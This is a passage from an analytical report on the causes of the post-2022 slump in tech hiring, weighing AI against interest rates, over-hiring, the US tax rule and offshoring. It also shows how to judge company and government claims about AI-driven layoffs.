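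Interest rates probably helped start the slump. Tech postings fell further in cities where other postings were also weak, which suggests that broader economic conditions mattered. In early 2025, tech postings were 51 percent below their pre-pandemic level in Boston, where other postings were down 8 percent, and 28 percent below it in Austin, where other postings were up 11 percent. But rates are a weaker explanation for why young people in AI-exposed jobs fared so much worse than young people in other jobs. In Tucker's government records, rate shocks appear to explain at most a quarter of that difference.

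### Correction of pandemic over-hiring

If technology firms hired too many people in 2021, hiring should have fallen most where it had risen most, and it did. Among the fields compared in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025), software was the only one where job postings more than doubled, and it then had the steepest fall. In 2024, employment in US computer and mathematical occupations was still 19 percent above its 2019 level, while total employment was only 2.4 percent above.

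Over-hiring can also push hiring below normal for a while, because firms need to reduce the surplus. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 engineers but has 1,200, and 1.2 percent leave each month. At its target size, it would normally hire 12 a month to replace those who leave. If it hires only six, it takes about 28 months to get down to 1,000. If engineers become reluctant to leave and the monthly rate falls to 0.8 percent, normal hiring is eight a month. If the firm hires only four, it takes about 42 months.

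A correction that began in March 2022 could therefore have lasted until mid-2024, or even late 2025. Over-hiring is a less convincing explanation for software postings being 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level in June 2026, because most firms should have used up their surplus by then. Postings that low would require a larger surplus, even fewer departures or a lasting fall in the number of engineers firms want. The payroll study also found that young people in exposed jobs lost ground at other employers, which over-hiring at technology firms cannot explain.

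The shift towards experienced staff came later than the crash. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) dates it to 2023 and finds it mainly in tech jobs. AI could explain that timing, but so could the layoffs of late 2022 and 2023, which gave employers more experienced applicants to choose from. Postings in Canada also shifted towards senior roles. By August 2025, postings for junior and standard tech roles were 25 percent below their early-2020 level, while those for senior and managerial roles were 5 percent above it, according to Decoder.ca's *Canada's Tech Freeze Hits Entry-Level Roles Hardest* (2025).

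### The US tax rule on software costs

American companies used to deduct their engineers' salaries from taxable income in the year they paid them. The 2017 tax law ended this for tax years beginning after December 31, 2021. Companies then had to spread the deduction over five years for work in the United States and 15 years for work abroad, as The Tax Adviser's *Defining software development costs* explains. For domestic work, they could deduct 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and the last 10 percent in the sixth.

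A company that takes in $10 million a year and spends all of it on American engineers makes no profit, so it would have owed no tax under the old rule. In the first year of the new rule, it could deduct only $1 million of that spending, which left a taxable profit of $9 million and a tax bill of $1.89 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. If its income and spending stayed the same, the bill would fall to $1.47 million in the second year and reach zero in the sixth, as deductions from earlier years built up. The rule was hardest on companies that were short of cash, and its effect on a company of constant size should have faded.

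The limit on R&D tax deductions is unlikely to have started the slump. Many companies expected Congress to repeal it before they had to pay. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) quotes a manager who said, "we really didn't plan for it." Final tax payments for 2022 came due in 2023, when hiring had already dropped a long way.

The rule could still have made the slump worse. Quartz linked it to job cuts at companies such as Twilio, Shopify and Coinbase, but those cuts coming after the rule took effect does not show that the rule caused them. Cowx and colleagues tested the rule's effect on research and development spending by comparing companies whose 2022 financial year ended in December, which the rule covered, with companies whose year ended in September, October or November, which it did not yet cover. They found that the rule reduced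 this spending by 4.5 percent on average, and by 11.6 percent at the companies that did the most research.

A cut of that size could reduce hiring a lot. If a firm with 1,000 engineers normally hires 144 a year, cutting its engineering staff by 4.5 percent through reduced hiring alone would mean 45 fewer hires, almost a third of the usual number. But research budgets also pay for equipment and outside services, so the effect on jobs was probably smaller. The study did not measure jobs, and it covers only listed companies, not the start-ups that the rule may have hurt most. Companies with plenty of money largely kept up their research and cut share buybacks and other investment instead, so the rule does not explain lower hiring at the richest technology firms well.

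#### Countries without the rule

Other countries provide another test, because the US rule did not apply to their own companies. By October 2025, US tech postings were 35 percent below their February 2020 level, and Indeed Hiring Lab found similar declines in Britain, France, Germany and Canada. Something these countries share must explain most of the fall. Interest rates rose in all five, and all had access to the same AI tools.

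These countries are an imperfect comparison because American companies also employ engineers there, and the tax rule treated foreign work more harshly than domestic work. The US fall has also been somewhat steeper than Canada's. In BetaKit's *Canadian tech job listings plunge below pre-pandemic levels*, the Indeed economist Brendon Bernard suggested that American firms might be automating faster, but the tax rule could also explain the difference. Poleg's *Software job postings across countries* shows that in August 2026, software postings were still below their 2020 level in most of the countries compared, but not in Australia.

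Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, including software development, on July 4, 2025. If losing the deduction had been the main obstacle to hiring, American hiring should have picked up then and outpaced hiring elsewhere. But US software postings had been rising since late February. Software's share of all postings has also grown in most other large rich countries, though not in Germany or France, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Restoring the deduction may have helped the American recovery but did not start it.

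### Offshoring, remote work and visa costs

If companies moved tech jobs to cheaper countries, postings should have fallen in rich countries and risen elsewhere. At first sight, they did. The eight emerging economies that Indeed Hiring Lab tracks saw their share of its tech postings rise from 16 percent in early 2020 to 28 percent by September 2025. Most of the postings in these eight economies are in India.

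The rise in emerging economies' share of tech postings exaggerates how much offshoring could have occurred, because much of that rise comes from the slump in rich countries. Of every 100 tech postings in early 2020, about 84 were in rich countries and 16 in emerging economies. By October 2025, the total had fallen to 82, with about 58 in rich countries and 24 in emerging economies. Even if all eight extra postings in emerging economies were jobs that had moved, they would account for only about three in ten of the 26 postings that rich countries lost. Offshoring could have been larger if postings in emerging economies would otherwise have fallen.

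The job titles whose postings fell most in the United States were also relatively weak in emerging economies, which is further evidence against offshoring as the main cause. If American firms had moved web development to India, for instance, postings for web developers should have grown there as they fell in the United States. The Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that outsourcing played "a subtle, but not primary" role. Raymond and Dillon likewise found no sign that adopting Copilot shifted hiring towards India.

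Remote work could encourage offshoring, and it could also make firms prefer experienced staff, since beginners find it harder to learn from colleagues they rarely meet. Across Europe, postings have fallen most in occupations with a lot of remote work, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *European Labour Market Trends* (2026). But many of those occupations are also highly exposed to AI, so this does little to separate the two explanations. Jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, are a better test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* found that employment of young people grew more slowly in these jobs than in less exposed jobs that also require being on site, so remote work cannot be the whole explanation.

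The new US visa fee came too late to explain the original slump. In September 2025, the government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to bring in engineers from abroad. The fee may have affected hiring since then, but it is unclear whether it raised or lowered it, because a company that does not pay the fee might hire someone already in the country, fill the job abroad or leave it empty.

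### More computer science graduates

American universities awarded roughly twice as many computing degrees in the early 2020s as a decade before. More graduates mean more applicants for each job, so some will search longer or settle for other work even if employers hire as many people as ever. This may have helped raise unemployment among recent graduates of all subjects, which SIEPR puts at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

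A larger supply of graduates gives employers no reason to advertise fewer jobs. It should lower starting pay and, if anything, encourage hiring. Yet the number of young developers on company payrolls has fallen, and their base pay has not lagged behind that of older developers.

Other evidence also makes a simple surplus unlikely. Frank and colleagues used university syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered skills that AI also has. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose education covered more of these skills found jobs faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations earned more in their first job. If employers had too many such graduates to choose from, or no longer needed their skills, these graduates would more likely have taken longer to find work and earned less. The syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier and the salaries are estimates, so this evidence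 is indirect.

### AI as a competitor for the budget

AI can also reduce hiring at a company where it does none of the staff's work. Data centres, chips and AI subscriptions cost money that the company could have spent on people. If a company wants to spend an extra $1 billion on data centres without borrowing or reducing its cash flow, it has to save $1 billion elsewhere. That would pay 4,000 engineers for a year at $250,000 each. Investors can have a similar effect when they move money from ordinary software start-ups to AI companies, because the start-ups then have less to spend on staff.

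SIEPR reports that some recent layoffs appear intended to free up cash for AI investment, but it does not estimate how many. The effect is hard to measure because a company that cuts recruiting and builds a data centre in the same year might have cut recruiting even without the data centre.

Hiring can fall "because of AI" in either case, but the two causes should leave different traces:

- *Where hiring falls.* If AI does the work, hiring should fall at any firm that uses it well, including a bank or a manufacturer. If AI spending is the cause, hiring should fall mainly at firms with very large AI budgets.
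- *Which jobs go.* Substitution should affect the jobs whose tasks AI can do. A company that only needs to save cash could just as easily hire fewer recruiters or marketing staff.
- *How long it lasts.* Hiring can recover from a spending squeeze once construction slows or the investment starts to pay off. If AI does the work, those jobs return only if cheaper software creates enough new demand, and better tools may put more jobs at risk.

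The Copilot study fits substitution better than a squeeze on hiring budgets. Hiring fell in junior coding jobs but not among accountants, and most of the firms were outside information technology. A coding assistant also costs far less than an engineer. But this evidence does not cover the companies that spend the most on data centres, where both effects could be large. One way to separate the effects at such a company is to ask whether it would fill its empty engineering posts if someone else paid for its data centres. If it would, the budget is limiting hiring. If it still would not need the engineers, AI may be doing their work.

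AI spending also creates jobs. In early 2025, US postings for machine-learning engineers were 59 percent above their early-2020 level, while those for software engineers were 49 percent below it, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Postings for data-centre technicians had also risen sharply. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026, more than 47 percent of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI. Rachitsky found that the tech job market was growing fast in late 2026, but mostly outside software. Some of the money that companies divert from ordinary engineering teams therefore pays other workers, and total tech employment could hold up while graduates trained for traditional programming jobs find fewer openings.

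### Which patterns point to AI

Other causes would also produce most of the patterns people cite as evidence that AI is replacing tech workers. For example, junior hiring often falls more than senior hiring in a downturn. The clearest exception is the fall in junior coding jobs after firms' scheduled GitHub reviews, because none of the other causes should depend on the date of a software contract. The payroll study found that young people fared worse mainly in jobs where users delegate tasks to AI. This also suggests that AI has an effect, but offshoring could produce the same pattern because companies can send well-defined tasks to contractors abroad.

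The table shows which patterns each cause should produce. It leaves out visa costs, which changed too late to have caused the slump, and graduate numbers, which should not reduce hiring.

| Pattern | AI doing the work | AI spending | Interest rates | Over-hiring | US tax rule | Offshoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hiring starts falling in March 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Possible |
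| Similar slumps in several rich countries | Yes | Possible | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| The same job titles are weak in rich and emerging economies | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | No |
| Junior hiring falls more than senior hiring | Yes | Possible | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Software postings are still well below their 2020 level in mid-2026 | Yes | Yes | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
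| Software postings rise from early 2025, as coding agents spread | Only if cheaper software raises demand | Possible, for AI-related jobs | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Young people in exposed jobs lose ground outside technology firms | Yes | Unlikely | Possible | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Young people lose ground mainly where users delegate tasks to AI | Yes | No | Unlikely | No | No | Possible |
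| Junior coding hires fall after a firm's GitHub review | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

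## Judging what companies say when they cut or freeze hiring

An announcement is good evidence of how many jobs a company's managers have decided to cut, in which departments and by when. It is weaker evidence of their reasons, because they choose the explanation with an audience in mind. Most announcements also concern layoffs, since a company has to tell people when it dismisses them but can decide not to open a vacancy without telling anyone.

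### What a company gains by naming AI

A company can make job cuts look like good news by attributing them to AI. If a software company blames weak sales, investors learn that its income will probably be lower next year, but if it credits AI, they hear that it can earn the same income with fewer staff. Executives who credit AI can also avoid admitting that they hired too many people, and companies that sell AI tools can present their own cuts as proof that the tools work.

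Companies also have reasons not to mention AI. Engineers have little reason to help introduce a tool they expect to replace them, and a company that blames AI for layoffs attracts attention from unions and politicians. Executives may therefore stress one reason to investors and another to staff without lying to either, since most large cuts have several causes.

### The Challenger counts

The most quoted American figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. It adds up the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they cite. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that they cited it for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. The table combines these counts with totals from *Challenger Report*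 (Blumenfeld, 2026) and monthly figures from CME Group (2026) and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | about 1,300 | 43,994 | 3% |
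| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

AI's share of cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Government cuts alone dropped 92 percent, to 23,794. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been 12 percent of them, so a little under half of the rise in AI's share comes from the increase in those cuts.

The monthly figures vary widely because a few large announcements dominate them. May and November accounted for 42 percent of the AI total for 2026. In November, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, more than any other industry, and Ohio had more cuts than any other state. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. One company's four-year plan may therefore account for much of November's count.

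Technology firms announced 178,450 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, the most of any industry, but that total does not show how many they blamed on AI. In November they announced only 6,949. Even if they blamed AI for all of them, other industries announced two-thirds of that month's AI-attributed cuts.

CME Group advises caution with the Challenger data, which draw on mass-layoff records from state labour departments and do not separate cuts due soon from cuts due later. Employers supply the reasons for the cuts themselves, and the categories overlap. Employers cited restructuring for 128,255 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). A company that reorganises its departments around AI could fairly give either "restructuring" or "AI" as the reason for its cuts. If employers had attributed a fifth of the restructuring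 cuts to AI instead, the AI count would have been 47 percent higher.

The count is an even weaker measure of hiring. A company that dismisses 1,000 people and then hires 1,200 with different skills adds 1,000 to the count, although it has grown. It would add nothing if it instead lost 1,000 people through resignations and replaced none of them. In 2026, announced hiring plans rose 36 percent even as AI-attributed cuts more than doubled. Those cuts are also small next to ordinary turnover. They come to about 13,000 a month in 2026, whereas American employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025.

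### Amazon, Block, IBM and Klarna

In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. On October 28, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a message that described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later, Jassy told analysts that the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed it to culture, meaning too many layers of management. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026.

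These statements are compatible if most of AI's effect on Amazon's staffing was still to come, but a journalist could quote any one of them alone. Amazon had also cut about 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, before AI could do much of its engineers' work. Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments* points to another possible motive, the cost of AI itself. Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. If each of the 30,000 lost jobs cost $250,000 a year, the cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, or less than 4 percent of that investment. Galetti said that Amazon would keep hiring in its most important areas, so the 30,000 is not the net change in its corporate staff.

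Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, changed his explanation for job cuts within a year. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, he told staff that the aim was not to replace people with AI. In February 2026 he announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He said the reason was that AI tools and smaller teams had changed how a company could work, and added that the business was strong. Block's shares rose by more than a fifth in after-hours trading.

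Block's layoffs may instead reflect earlier over-hiring. The company grew from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, and Dorsey had capped its headcount at 12,000 before he gave AI as a reason for cuts. Even after the 2026 layoffs, Block would still be about 50 percent larger than before the pandemic. Dorsey accepted that the company had over-hired but said it had corrected the problem in 2024. Coding agents also improved a great deal between his two statements, which supports his account. Still, a company can rarely show within weeks that 6,000 people can do the work of 10,000, so the February announcement is better evidence of what Dorsey expected from AI than of what AI had already done.

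IBM has gone from announcing a hiring slowdown to announcing more hiring. In 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that IBM would pause or slow hiring for back-office jobs and that AI could replace about 7,800 of them over five years. In 2025 he said that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but total employment had risen because IBM was hiring more programmers and salespeople. That November IBM announced it would cut a low single-digit percentage of its workforce. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that IBM would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. She said it had rewritten the jobs so junior developers would spend less time on routine code and more with customers.

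LaMoreaux did not give a starting number, so "triple" is hard to interpret. If IBM once hired 300 graduates a year and had since cut to 100, tripling would only restore the old level. The statement was also a plan, made early in the year, and IBM sells AI products to employers who may worry about how their own staff will react. Still, the statement does show that one large technology firm saw a business reason to hire juniors for jobs that AI had changed. LaMoreaux argued that a company that stops hiring juniors will later run short of experienced staff.

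Klarna, a Swedish payments company closer to a bank than to a software firm, is the usual example of a reversal. In late 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier because AI could do the work. In May 2025 he said that focusing too much on cost had made customer service worse, and that Klarna was recruiting people for it again.

The reversal was narrower than many headlines implied. Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to fewer than 3,000 in late 2025, so the company kept shrinking even after the reversal. Outside contractors had handled much of its customer service, and Klarna's headcount does not include their workers, whether they lose the work or get it back. Klarna also began shrinking before ChatGPT was released. It laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, shortly before a funding round cut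 its valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when Siemiatkowski made his strongest claims about AI, and a story of growth without hiring would appeal to investors.

### An AI developer's own staff

If AI reduces the need for engineers, the effect might appear first at the companies that build it. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Yet the company, founded in 2021, had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That total covers every department, so it does not show whether the number of engineers was rising or falling.

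AI writing 90 percent of a firm's code does not show that the firm needs fewer engineers. If 100 engineers write as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI's share is 90 percent and the firm still employs 100 engineers. If the total amount of code stays the same and people write a tenth of it, AI's share is also 90 percent, but the firm may need far fewer engineers.

Revenue per employee is no better a measure of labour saved. Anthropic's reached $6.6 million over 12 months, compared with $1.4 million in an earlier period. At the old ratio, the company would have needed about 25,000 employees to earn the same revenue, but that does not mean AI saved it from hiring another 20,000 people. Customers largely pay for a model that runs on computers, and serving more of them does not take proportionally more staff.

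Anthropic is also a poor guide to other technology firms. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and staff costs were about 19 percent of that revenue. A company growing that fast may need more engineers even if each one gets far more done, unlike a mature software firm with flat sales. A better test would compare the number of engineers at each seniority level, year by year, with the company's hiring plan from before it used coding agents.

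### What employers tell the authorities

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. The state's advance notice form has a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and employers that tick it must also say which technology was responsible, according to the National Law Review.

In almost a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Amazon's blank box is consistent with what Jassy told analysts in October.

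If New York employers had blamed AI as often as employers in Challenger's national count for 2025, they would have attributed about 1,300 job losses to it in their notices. But a few large companies make most of the AI-attributed cuts, so the number of employers is a better guide than the number of jobs to how surprising it is that nobody ticked the box. If 5 percent of employers were willing to tick it, the chance that none of 162 would do so is about 1 in 4,000. If only 1 percent were willing, the chance is about 1 in 5. The filings therefore suggest that very few employers will tell the state that automation contributed to a layoff, but they don't show whether this is because automation rarely contributes to layoffs.

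The National Law Review gives the same two readings: AI does not contribute to mass layoffs in New York, or businesses do not report it. The second is plausible because ticking the box gains an employer nothing and may attract bad publicity. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

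California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, will require more detail from employers when it takes effect in 2027. When AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice will have to list the job functions that the technology will take over, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish quarterly summaries. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) reports that the law does not change which employers must give notice or the penalties for failing to. An employer can still decide that AI was a minor cause and leave the information out.

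The California law does not require employers to report hiring freezes. Earlier versions of the bill would have made employers notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI, with a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to do so. In one version, this applied only if AI was the sole cause, which few employers would have had to concede. The final law instead requires a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The lack of a reporting requirement matters because policymakers have no reliable data on hiring freezes, among other things, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis written while the bill was under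 debate.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their layoff notices whether AI or another technological change is behind the cuts. A second New York measure, which both houses passed in June 2026, would cover hiring directly. It would require firms with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In Congress, a bipartisan Senate bill would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

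### The dispute over "AI washing"

"AI washing" is the charge that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The New York filings support it, since companies that praise AI to investors do not name it on an official form. Anonymous surveys also support it, with more than 90 percent of executives reporting that AI had no effect on employment at their firm. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some companies were AI washing but that some of the displacement was real. His company sells the technology, so he had little reason to play down what it can do.

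However, AI does seem to reduce hiring at some firms, and companies sometimes have reasons to hide it. Junior coding hires fell after firms' scheduled GitHub reviews, though no press release blamed AI. Most companies in Anthropic's customer interviews said they were hiring less because of AI, but few described layoffs. An official count of layoffs would miss nearly all of this reduction in hiring.

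Both errors can occur at once, so the Challenger share cannot settle the dispute. The table shows two invented sets of 100 job cuts. In each set, employers give AI as the reason for 20 cuts, close to the actual share in 2026.

| | AI causes few cuts | AI causes many cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts that AI caused | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, cuts where the employer names AI | 6 | 18 |
| Cuts with other causes | 90 | 70 |
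| Of these, cuts where the employer names AI | 14 | 2 |
| Share of AI explanations that are true | 30% | 90% |

The count is twice the true number in the first case and a third too low in the second. Telling which case is closer to the truth requires information from outside the announcements, such as a comparison with similar firms that do not use the tools.

The disagreement is partly about what words mean. If a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work next year, AI still caused the cut, though critics may call that explanation false. Whether the expectation was right is a separate question, and the number of people the company later hires back will help answer it. "AI washing" is a fair description only if the company would have made the same cut without AI, which outsiders can seldom prove from one announcement.

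### Checking a new announcement

- Read the company's own text and write down exactly what it commits to. A layoff, a pause in hiring and a target for 2030 are different things, and a company can often meet a distant target without dismissing anyone.
- Look for the work that AI will take over. Challenger and Lightcast both say that a credible plan has to name it, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). "An agent now answers 60 percent of support tickets" is a claim that someone can test, while "AI lets us work in smaller teams" is not.
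- Check whether the tool was in use before the cut, and for how long. If staff received it last month, the company is acting on a forecast.
- Compare what executives told investors, staff and the state. An explanation that appears only on earnings calls deserves less weight.
- Find the headcount for 2019, for the 2021–22 boom and for today, along with recent sales growth. If the cut only takes the company back towards its old size while sales are weak, it needs no help from AI to explain it.
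- See which jobs went. Cuts that fall evenly on recruiters, lawyers and programmers look more like a budget target than like the effect of a coding tool.
- Return after six months and search the company's vacancies for the same work, including jobs abroad, contract posts and new titles. If it is advertising the old jobs again, the explanation was wrong or the tool did not do what managers expected. If sales have grown and the jobs have not come back, the claim about AI has become more believable.
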